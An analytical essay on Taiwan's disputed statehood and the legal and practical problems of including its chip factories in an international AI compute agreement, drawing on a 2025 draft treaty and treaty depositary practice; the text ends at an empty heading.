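# Taiwan's contested statehood and its place in an international AI compute agreement

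## Taiwan's legal position and the idea of a compute agreement

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, on an island off the south-east coast of China. Its official name is the Republic of China, after the state that ruled the mainland until 1949. That year the Communist Party won the civil war and founded the People's Republic of China in Beijing, and the defeated government moved to Taipei. The People's Republic has never controlled Taiwan, but it claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

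Taiwan's factories make most of the world's leading-edge chips (those made with the most advanced manufacturing processes in volume production), and companies use such chips to train and run their strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers want governments to restrain AI by limiting the supply and use of these chips. A *compute agreement* is an international agreement that limits, tracks or inspects the chips behind advanced AI ("compute" means computing power). Such an agreement could hardly work unless it covered Taiwan's factories, but most treaties are between states, and most governments do not treat Taiwan as a state.

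### Who recognises Taiwan

Taiwan's voters elect their own president and legislature. The government of Lai Ching-te, president since 2024, collects taxes, commands an army, issues passports and runs a customs service, and Beijing administers none of these functions. Taiwan mostly lacks recognition, the formal act by which one government accepts another as the government of a state.

Blanchard reported in a November 2026 Reuters story, *Ties with Paraguay unaffected, Taiwan says after president resigns*, that only 12 countries still have diplomatic relations with Taiwan. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews lists them in *巴紐逼撤館！台灣主動關閉駐處、撤人停援 美國務院發聲挺台*. Seven are in Latin America and the Caribbean (Belize, Guatemala, Haiti, Paraguay, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines), three are in the Pacific (the Marshall Islands, Palau and Tuvalu), and the other two are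 Eswatini, in Africa, and the Holy See. None of the 12 has a significant chip industry.

Beijing persuaded ten governments to switch diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to China between December 2016 and January 2024, according to *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Nauru was the most recent. China has continued to apply pressure since then. In October 2026, it sanctioned ministers from Paraguay and Belize over their ties to Taiwan, as Blanchard notes.

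Taiwan maintains unofficial relations with states that do not recognise it, through offices that do much of an embassy's work under another name. In August 2025 it had such offices in 58 UN member states, according to the Congressional Research Service. These offices are vulnerable too. Papua New Guinea announced in July 2026 that it would close Taiwan's office there, and later gave the staff a deadline to leave. On 6 November Taiwan closed the office itself, ended its aid programmes and stopped buying the country's liquefied natural gas on the spot market. In 1999, according to NOWnews, a prime minister of Papua New Guinea announced that he recognised Taiwan. He then lost office, and his successors soon withdrew the recognition, although nothing about Taiwan itself had changed.

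### Whether Taiwan is a state

International lawyers usually start from the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty between the United States and its Latin American neighbours. Its first article lists four qualifications for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Taiwan has the first three on any ordinary reading. As evidence of the fourth, it can point to its 12 diplomatic partners and its trade agreements with others.

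Whether Taiwan counts as a state depends partly on what recognition does. On the *declaratory* theory, which the convention adopts, a state exists once the facts are in place, and other governments only acknowledge it. On the *constitutive* theory, recognition is part of what makes a state, and Taiwan has only 12 recognitions. Most lawyers lean towards the declaratory view, which ought to favour Taiwan.

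The jurist James Crawford argued in *The Creation of States in International Law* that Taiwan was not a state because it had never unequivocally claimed to be one separate from China. Its constitution dates from 1947, when the Republic of China governed the mainland, and no government in Taipei has formally declared a new state. President Lai Ching-te maintains that the Republic of China is already sovereign and does not need to declare independence. Crawford's argument is serious, but it is based on what Taipei has said and does not dispute that Taipei governs Taiwan.

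Beijing requires any country that wants diplomatic relations with it to forgo official relations with Taiwan, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Governments therefore have to choose, and nearly all choose Beijing. Since most did not reach their position by applying the Montevideo criteria, their refusal to recognise Taiwan is weak evidence about whether it meets the factual tests for statehood, but very good evidence about how they would behave if Taiwan asked to sign a treaty beside them.

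### One-China principle and one-China policy

The *one-China principle*, often confused with the *one-China policy*, is Beijing's position that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the People's Republic is its sole legal government. Beijing therefore considers Taiwan a province with no right to act as a state, a view that Taipei rejects.

A *one-China policy* is another government's stance on the same question, and it need not accept all of Beijing's position. These policies differ in the verbs they use for Beijing's claim to Taiwan. When the United States switched its recognition to Beijing on 1 January 1979, it recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China but only "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. Canada had "taken note" of Beijing's claim in 1970, and Japan said in 1972 that it "fully understands and respects"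 Beijing's position. A government can keep to any of these formulas without saying that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has taken no position on Taiwan's sovereignty since 1979. It neither recognises Taiwan as a sovereign state nor endorses Beijing's claim to the island. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides the legal basis for the unofficial relationship between the United States and Taiwan.

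Since 1994 the United States has supported Taiwan's membership of international organisations that do not require statehood, and has encouraged its "meaningful participation" in those that do. Congress later wrote a version of this policy into law in a 2019 act, which it has since amended. The act now makes it US policy to advocate Taiwan's membership of every organisation that does not require statehood and in which the United States takes part, and to seek observer status for Taiwan in other appropriate organisations.

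The line between organizations that require statehood and those that do not is sometimes unclear. The International Monetary Fund admits only "countries", but in 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the US representative there to push for Taiwan's admission. Existing US policy would point to full membership for Taiwan in a compute agreement that did not require members to be states, and to a seat without a vote at best in one that did.

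Beijing's main legal argument against even that rests on UN General Assembly Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971. The resolution's bearing on Taiwan is still disputed.

### Why chips, and what kind of agreement

Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms and send them across a border in seconds, but computing power depends on physical chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through chips: large stocks are hard to hide, suppliers can withhold them, inspectors can count them, and very few firms can make them. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories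 need.

A rough calculation shows how a rule about AI turns into a rule about chips. In 2023 the US government asked developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, an order that it has since revoked. Nvidia's H100, a chip that dates from 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and might average 40 per cent of that in practice. So the run takes

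10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

which is about 8,000 years of work for one chip. A developer who wanted to finish in three months would need some 32,000 of them. At roughly $30,000 apiece, that is close to a billion dollars of hardware, before the buildings and the electricity. Purchases on that scale leave traces.

Proposals for compute agreements differ in the measures they would use. The most direct is a cap on the size of a training run or on the number of chips that a country or company may hold. A registry would record each AI chip's owner, location and sales. Inspections would let outsiders visit data centres to check that the declared chips are there, and perhaps to check what they have been computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) combines several of these ideas. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training,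 developers would keep records that let inspectors verify the run, and monitoring of the supply chain would prevent anyone from stockpiling chips in secret. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, went further in 2025 and drafted an entire agreement, in which a coalition led by the US and China would limit the scale of training and track chips to verify the limits.

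Nobody can check compliance with a compute cap without knowing where the chips are, so the cap depends on a registry. The registry in turn depends on an accurate first entry for each chip. The obvious place to make that entry is the factory, before the chip goes anywhere else, and most AI chips are made in Taiwan.

Basing an agreement on chips has weaknesses. Algorithms improve, so developers can do more each year with the same hardware, and a fixed cap becomes less restrictive unless the parties keep lowering it. New chips are also faster than the H100, so a developer needs fewer of them for the same work, which makes them harder for inspectors to find. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and a registry that began at the factory would miss all of them. I think these problems are more a reason to start counting early than a reason not to count, but an agreement that ignored them would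 not last long.

### Where diplomacy stands

No compute agreement exists, and as of late November 2026 no government is known to be negotiating one. The United States restricts which AI chips China may buy, but it does this through export controls, which are U.S. law and do not limit its own compute.

The United States and China have held talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva in 2024, under the Biden administration, but achieved little. The current talks began with Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, after which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

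During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both official texts. The White House version calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese version calls it the "AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had made clear which incidents would count or what it would have to tell the other.

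Several specialists told VOA, for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that the talks might produce an incident notification system but not comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what US-China relations would allow.

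Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he hoped the two sides would use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was describing an exchange of good practice, and did not suggest a limit on anyone's chips.

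By Bessent's account, the Shenzhen talks produced one understanding on AI. He told CNBC afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a broader and vaguer statement from Xi, that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. At the end of the month, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported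 that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding is broader than the one Xi and Joe Biden reached in November 2024, which affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put the earlier one in writing.

The two sides moved apart on chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese customers who rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that China could buy under licence. At the summit, Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA, which would include a compute agreement. The two presidents expect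 to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Taiwan has no part in these talks. The American and Chinese texts both describe a dialogue between two countries, and neither provides for a third participant. The two governments do discuss Taiwan, however. In May Xi called it the most important issue in relations between China and the United States, as Sherry Hsiao recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. He raised it again in Shenzhen, and Trump replied, according to the Global Times, that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Hsiao thinks Washington will find it increasingly hard to treat Taiwan and AI as separate issues, because the American AI industry runs on Taiwanese hardware. She wants US officials to make the case for Taiwan's stability to Beijing on those grounds, though this would still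 leave Taiwan out of the dialogue.

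## What a compute agreement would require of Taiwan

Washington and Beijing can discuss AI without Taiwan. But if they wanted to count chips, they would have to start in Taiwanese factories, and someone with authority there would have to let inspectors in.

### Taiwan's share of production

An AI chip passes through several plants before it is ready to use. A fab (a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers) produces the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic. A packaging plant joins that die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and an assembly plant builds the finished chips into servers.

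Taiwan's position is strongest in logic chips. Factories in Taiwan make about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Chipmakers label their processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation with denser circuits. The OECD places AI accelerators for data centres among the products of the 3, 4 and 5 nanometre processes. Fabs working at 5 nanometres or below need ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

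The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), similarly puts TSMC's share of the advanced logic that goes into AI chips at about 90 per cent. According to the paper, most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. The Stimson figure covers Taiwan rather than TSMC, but the difference is small for now because TSMC still does nearly all of its advanced work there.

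Taiwan's share is lower under wider definitions of "advanced". In the Taipei Times (2023), an industry researcher forecast that Taiwan's share of contract manufacturing at 7, 5 and 3 nanometres would fall from 80 per cent to 66 per cent by 2026. The forecast includes 7-nanometre chips, which are a generation behind those in current AI servers.

TSMC also dominates CoWoS, the packaging method for frontier AI chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale or yield. The memory comes from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble most of the world's AI servers, but they do much of this in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere, so their market share overstates how much assembly happens in Taiwan. Other governments could inspect the plants abroad without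 Taipei's permission.

The main effort to move leading-edge production out of Taiwan is TSMC's site in Arizona. One fab there already makes 4-nanometre chips for customers that include Apple and Nvidia, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* (2026). A 3-nanometre fab should reach volume production in the second half of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to start moving equipment into a third fab in September 2027. The site already supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026), though most of Apple's processors go into phones and computers rather than data centres. If Taiwan makes nine-tenths of the most advanced logic chips, Arizona and all other sites outside Taiwan, including those in South Korea, together make the remaining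 tenth.

TSMC's production in Arizona will grow. In July 2026 the company raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, enough for 12 leading-edge chip and packaging plants according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Even when all of them are built, only about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond will be in the United States, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. The Stimson Center likewise expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. An agreement that covered American and Chinese fabs but not Taiwanese ones would therefore miss most new AI chips, even after the Arizona site is complete.

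### The 2025 draft agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the fullest published text of a compute agreement, with 15 articles and a commentary on each. It is a good test case because it is very strict, so an arrangement that satisfied it would probably satisfy a milder agreement too. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they describe their numbers as guesses.

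The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored facility.

Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips, or the capacity to make them, if unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence. If Taiwan were not a party, this would rule out TSMC's main AI business and large AI data centres on the island.

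Article III makes the United States and China the initial members of an Executive Council, which sets policy and the budget and takes all its "proactive" decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body handles daily tracking and inspection. The Council appoints the body's director-general, and either Council member can veto the body's decisions. The Council may later admit other members, but the draft names none.

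Article VI covers production. The technical body would coordinate tracking of every new AI chip from fabrication, through testing, packaging and assembly, to installation in a declared facility. AI chip production must stop wherever tracking is not in place. Transfers of finished chips between parties carry a presumption of approval, but each transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties, requires the Council's consensus after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will divert the machine or leave the agreement. The Council may also cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no party can stockpile them and then withdraw.

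Sales of AI chips and the equipment to make them would face a presumption of denial if the buyer were a non-party. Parties would also need the technical body's authorisation to sell non-parties other chips made at 28 nanometres or better, or the machines for making them. TSMC began volume production at 28 nanometres in 2011, so a non-party Taiwan would need permission to import equipment even for fairly ordinary chips.

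Membership would also subject Taiwan to Article VIII, which restricts research into better fabrication methods and more efficient designs for AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this research and monitor the rest. TSMC maintains its position by introducing a new process every two or three years, and the draft would put that work under the control of a body that answers to Washington and Beijing.

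### A batch of chips, with Taiwan outside and inside

Suppose that TSMC makes 10,000 AI chips, each as powerful as an H100, for a data centre in Japan. Suppose also that Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip sustains about 10^15 operations a second in training, a higher rate than in the earlier H100 calculation because they use a less precise number format. The batch would reach the prohibited level in

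10^24 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^5 seconds,

or about 28 hours. One unrecorded shipment of this size could defeat the whole agreement.

If Taiwan is not a party to the agreement, the Dutch government must by default refuse to let ASML supply the new lithography machines and spare parts that TSMC's fab needs. TSMC also needs high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. This memory probably counts as an advanced chip even if it does not count as an AI chip, so the Korean seller needs authorisation. The technical body could grant exceptions in both cases, but Beijing could veto them.

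Article VI requires production to stop wherever nobody is tracking it, but a treaty does not bind a government that has not accepted it, so Taipei would have no duty under the agreement to admit inspectors or close TSMC's fab. If it let production continue, chips would leave the fab without a reliable first entry in any registry.

Japan would then want to import them. Under Article V, a party must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve it. The draft presumes approval for sales between parties and denial for sales to non-parties, but has no rule for purchases from a non-party. It also calls for the sending and receiving parties to arrange custody together, but in this case no party would be sending the chips. Japan would have to ask for special treatment, and Beijing could again refuse.

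A non-party would also be exposed to Article XII, which allows parties to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, party or not, who works toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement's rules. These actions include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The article forbids annexation and using such actions as a pretext for taking territory. But it would still give Beijing a legal argument for using force against Taiwanese facilities, and few in Taipei would find the safeguards reassuring.

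If Taiwan were to become a party, Beijing's consent would matter most at the moment of entry. The draft has no participation clause specifying who may join, but its preamble opens with "The States concluding this Agreement". Beijing would therefore have to take part in an agreement among states alongside a government it regards as provincial. Nothing in the text obliges it to do so, and the agreement could not work without China.

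Once inside the agreement, TSMC could buy Korean memory freely, subject to tracking, and inspectors would have a right to monitor the fab. The sale to Japan would carry a presumption of approval, so Beijing could veto a shipment but would not have to agree to each one. Buying the lithography machine would be harder because every transfer of chipmaking equipment needs a consensus of the Council. Either Beijing or Washington could therefore stop TSMC from replacing or expanding its tools by withholding its vote. A cap on chip production would also need both votes, so Beijing could not impose one on Taiwan without Washington's agreement.

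Once the chips reach Japan, Taiwan's status would not affect the rules on their use, which would be the same for chips from Arizona. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would have to approve in writing any training run above 10^22 operations, a total this batch could reach in about 17 minutes.

Membership would change the kind of consent TSMC needs from Beijing. Outside the agreement, most of its trade would depend on exceptions. As a party, it could sell chips under a favourable presumption, but only after Beijing had accepted its membership. It would still depend on Beijing's vote to obtain new equipment.

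All of this treats Taiwan as separate from China, which Beijing would dispute. Article VI presumes denial for "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". In Beijing's view, Taiwan is part of China, a party state, so under the agreement TSMC would be an ordinary Chinese company and Beijing would be responsible for its fabs. If the Council requested a surprise inspection, the nation in which the site is located would have to grant access within 24 hours. Beijing would claim to be that nation, but only Taipei could let the inspectors in. A real treaty would need wording that avoided the question of Taiwan's status or a side agreement that settled who must act.

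### What the draft offers Taiwan

Scher and colleagues write in their commentary on Article III that Taiwan "complicates our agreement concept". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan under a trilateral arrangement with Taiwan and the United States, and they suggest that negotiators could work out something similar for chips. They would also encourage Taiwan to adhere to the agreement through formal arrangements, declarations that it considers itself bound by the agreement's principles, or both. Taiwan would also open its sites to routine inspections, surprise inspections or both.

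Neither suggestion appears in the articles, and the commentary does not work out their consequences. Even if Taiwan promised to obey and admitted every inspector, it would still be a non-party. Article I would therefore deny it AI chips and the means to make them, and Article VI would presume against selling it a lithography machine. The chip draft makes exports depend on membership, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes exports to countries without nuclear weapons depend on inspection, whether or not the buyer has joined. The chip draft's drafters could add a sentence treating a non-party that has made these commitments as a party for trade purposes, but Beijing would have to accept it.

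The nuclear precedent is also weaker than the commentary suggests. The government in Taipei signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the United Nations, although Scher and colleagues describe Taiwan as adhering to the treaty "without having signed it". Taiwan's later nuclear commitments grew out of a treaty it had been able to join, and a new compute agreement would have no earlier signature to build on.

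A trilateral arrangement for chips would also need an inspectorate. The IAEA, an existing agency with a large board of governments, has that role in the nuclear case. The draft would give it to the Coalition Technical Body, where Beijing has a veto. Beijing could therefore block the arrangement even if Taiwan never asked to become a party.

### Other verification proposals

Much of the other work on verifying AI agreements depends on access to chip factories, but it focuses far more on what inspectors should check than on whose permission they would need.

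Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres. Governments could locate chips by monitoring the fabs, then keep watch on the chips with cameras or on-chip devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading the report as an answer to how the United States and China would check each other's compliance. They add that export controls can help by concentrating AI computing in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. Taiwan's government would still have to take part for as long as TSMC's fabs stayed where they are, however concentrated AI computing became.

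*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors examine a sample of chips partway through production to confirm that they contain the required mechanisms. It also proposes continuous monitoring of the factories. One of its precedents is the nuclear test-ban treaty, under which an on-site inspection would begin with a request from a state party. If a compute agreement copied that rule and Taiwan were not a party, Taiwan could receive inspectors but could not request inspections of others.

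*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines a hypothetical treaty that obliges "state parties" to ensure that AI chips in "the state's territory" have unique identifiers and other required features. Each state would also have to report the locations of its chips and of the machines that make them. These phrases are clear for most countries, but to apply them to TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, the treaty's members would have to either decide whose territory Taiwan is or leave the world's largest source of AI chips unreported.

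Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the Scher draft. By their count, six provide for tracking chip production and three for inspecting fabs. They assess only technical feasibility and expressly leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. That limit is reasonable for a technical paper, but it affects one of their more optimistic conclusions. They expect that governments can keep new chips under control because, in the worst case, governments can halt production by closing only a handful of fabs. Most of the relevant fabs are in Taiwan, so Taipei would have to agree to shut down its most valuable industry, or be forced to.

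The same difficulty would arise under an agreement that did not need Taiwanese chips. Scher and colleagues consider a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring fails. Under such a ban, TSMC would have to stop making AI chips, and the agreement would need a way to check that it had.

### Five needs

The draft and the worked example give five needs for judging any arrangement for Taiwan. A milder agreement, such as a registry without a cap, would have weaker versions of the same needs.

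Other governments would need a binding promise from Taiwan. They would be giving up training runs or chip sales, and would want to know that Taiwan had accepted the same rules and that somebody could hold it to them. A president's declaration may create no duty towards anyone in particular. Taiwanese law would also have to bind TSMC, because the government's promise would not by itself bind the company.

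The agreement would also need *access for inspectors* to fabs and packaging plants. Because the supply chain is narrow, a few teams could cover most of the production. Under a 1987 US-Soviet missile treaty, inspectors could stay outside a factory and weigh, and sometimes x-ray, the vehicles leaving it. Scher and colleagues concede that chips are harder to identify from the outside, and the same production lines make chips for smartphones. Inspectors would probably have to go inside, where they could learn a good deal about TSMC's methods and customers. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Taipei could hardly accept that for its most important company, so an arrangement for Taiwan would need tighter rules on who sees the data.

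Taiwan would need *lawful trade with parties* to the agreement, the need most easily overlooked in the nuclear comparison. TSMC depends on Dutch machines, Korean memory and American designs, and most of its customers are abroad. If the agreement treated Taiwan as an outsider in trade, Taiwan would gain nothing by obeying the rules, and TSMC's customers would lose their main supplier. An arrangement would have to cover equipment as well as chips, because a fab that cannot replace its tools will soon fall behind the leading edge.

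Since the draft has no expiry date, the arrangement would need to survive political change. Taiwan elects a president every four years, and so does the United States, on which a trilateral arrangement would depend. A new government in either place might want to revise what its predecessor accepted, and Beijing might stop tolerating the arrangement after an unrelated dispute. Parties to the draft must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and must then surrender or disable their large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Taiwan would lose its fabs, or at least their most valuable contents, so the exit rule would bind it more tightly than almost any other member. A bare declaration would bind Taiwan too loosely, because Taipei could withdraw it almost immediately.

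Finally, Taiwan would need *a voice in decisions*. The Council could cap Taiwan's main export, withhold approval for new equipment, or change the agreement itself, all without Taiwan's vote. Most parties would also lack a vote, but few would have so much of their economy at stake, and none would face a Council member that claims all of their territory. The draft allows the Council to invite selected parties to take part in its debates and see sensitive information, without a vote. Only parties can be invited, so Taiwan would not qualify if it followed the rules by declaration rather than as a party.

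## How a treaty decides who may join

Taiwan could get much of what it would need from a compute agreement, above all lawful trade and a say in decisions, most easily by being a party. A treaty's participation clause determines who can be one. The published drafts either leave this open or assume that all members will be states. For example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) begins "The States Parties to this Treaty".

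### Participation clauses

The broadest wording opens a treaty to "all States". The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty uses it, and the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, notes that it is common in disarmament, human rights and environmental treaties intended for universal membership. The drafters of a compute agreement would probably try it first, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a state.

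The *Vienna formula* replaces judgements about statehood with a list of who may join a treaty. It is named after the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is open to members of the UN, its specialised agencies (such as the World Health Organization) or the IAEA, to parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state that the General Assembly invites. The 1992 climate convention has a similar clause. The formula dates from the Cold War, when governments disagreed about whether East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam were states. A permanent member of the Security Council could veto an applicant for UN membership, but no country had a veto in the specialised agencies, so an applicant could qualify by joining one of those. Taiwan belongs to none of the listed bodies, so the formula excludes it without anyone having to rule on its statehood.

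Some treaties also admit participants that are not independent states. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea admits Namibia (then under South African rule), certain self-governing territories and international organisations. Taiwan could not use the clause on territories, which covers only those whose self-government the UN has recognised. Other treaties have let Taiwan take part as a "separate customs territory" or a "fishing entity".

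According to the handbook, such clauses are exceptional and usually depend on a parent state giving the territory permission to join. Britain gave Hong Kong this permission, and China has since allowed it to take part in trade agreements separately. Taiwan's government would not join on the basis of Beijing's permission, so a clause for Taiwan would have to be based on the powers that government actually exercises.

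### What the depositary does

A government joins a treaty by sending a signed document, called an instrument, to the depositary. Under the Vienna Convention, the depositary keeps the original text, checks that each instrument is in "due and proper form" and notifies the other parties. It must act impartially and refer any dispute about its work to the states concerned. Most of this is clerical, but to accept an instrument, a depositary must have some view on whether the sender is entitled to join.

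The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 500 treaties. The United Nations' *Summary of Practice of the Secretary-General as Depositary of Multilateral Treaties* (1999) explains that he regards the status of disputed territories as a highly political question beyond his authority. In 1973 the General Assembly told him to follow its practice for treaties open to "all States" and to ask for its opinion when in doubt. That year, for example, the Assembly invited Guinea-Bissau and North Vietnam to the law of the sea conference and called them states, so he treated them as states.

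Recognition by some governments is not enough to meet the UN's "all States" test. An entity that emerged from the break-up of Yugoslavia once sought consultative status at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which would have let it join some of the commission's treaties. Several states had recognised it, but the UN turned it down because it did not yet meet the test. Recognition by Taiwan's 12 diplomatic partners would be unlikely to be enough either.

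A UN agency's decision to admit an entity can settle whether the UN treats it as a state. The Cook Islands govern themselves, but New Zealand was responsible for their foreign affairs and defence, and the UN long doubted that they were a state. The World Health Organization admitted them in 1984, and the Secretary-General took this as settling the question. In principle Taiwan could follow the same route, and Beijing would have no veto. But Taiwan would need votes from a majority of health ministries, and nearly all of their governments have diplomatic relations with Beijing.

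The Secretary-General has a settled practice on Taiwan, based on Resolution 2758. The United Nations handbook states that he will not accept instruments from the "Taiwan Province of China". This practice would apply to a compute agreement deposited with him, regardless of how the resolution is best read.

In Palestine's case, the depositary accepted its instruments and some parties objected. The General Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state in 2012, and the UN's chief lawyer concluded that it could join "all States" treaties, as The Trench's *Palestine* recounts. Palestine later submitted accessions to 16 treaties, including the treaty governing the International Criminal Court. The Secretary-General checked the form of the documents, accepted them and informed all the states concerned, according to the United Nations' *Note to correspondents*.

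Canada replied in a note circulated by the United Nations (2015) that Palestine was not a state and that the parties to a treaty, not the depositary, decide the legal questions an instrument raises. In a statement in Scoop's *Palestinian Efforts to Accede to the Rome Statute of the ICC*, the United States similarly denied that the UN's actions as depositary showed that a Palestinian state existed.

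An accepted instrument puts a newcomer on the list of parties, but a state that objects can still refuse to treat the newcomer as one. This refusal has little effect under a human rights treaty, because each party's main duties are towards people under its own rule. A chip registry, however, depends on the parties accepting one another's records. If Beijing declared that it had no treaty relations with Taiwan, it could reject every record that originated in a Taiwanese fab.

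The United States' past objections to Palestine joining treaties would also make it harder for it to sponsor Taiwan. In 2018 it rejected Palestine's accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention, saying Palestine was not a sovereign state (United Nations, 2018). A year later it objected to Palestine's accession to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which it said was open only to sovereign states and regional economic organisations (United Nations, 2019). The United States takes no position on Taiwan's sovereignty, so it could hardly insist that Taiwan fits a clause limited to states.

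### Governments as depositaries

Negotiators can avoid the Secretary-General by choosing another depositary. The NPT has three: Britain, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. The United Nations handbook explains that some Cold War treaties used joint depositaries because the negotiators wanted everyone to join but could not acknowledge certain governments. If one depositary would not deal with a government, that government could deposit its instrument with another.

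Palestine used this system in February 2015, when it deposited its NPT accession in Moscow. The Dutch government's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* reproduces the objections that followed in April. The United States, also a depositary of the treaty, denied that Palestine was a state, and Canada declared that the treaty had no effect between Canada and Palestine.

A government acting as depositary can apply its own view of who is a state, although it must still act impartially. Its decision does not bind the UN Secretary-General. The Marshall Islands joined the International Civil Aviation Organization, apparently by depositing an instrument with the United States, while they were still formally a UN trust territory. The Secretary-General did not accept their instruments for treaties deposited with him until the Security Council declared the trusteeship over in 1990.

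A friendly depositary would help Taiwan only if the participation clause also let Taiwan join without being classed as a state. As depositary, Washington could receive an instrument from Taiwan as one of several listed "participants" without contradicting its policy, but it could not easily receive one from Taiwan as a state.

Negotiators can also leave the decision to the treaty's own governing body. A 1963 sugar protocol was open to any "Government" invited to an earlier conference, and Southern Rhodesia, a British territory that was not independent, applied to join. According to the United Nations summary, the Secretary-General concluded that the International Sugar Council could decide. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the equivalent body would be the Executive Council, where Beijing could block Taiwan's application, so Taiwan would be safer if the original text named it.

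### Signing without recognising

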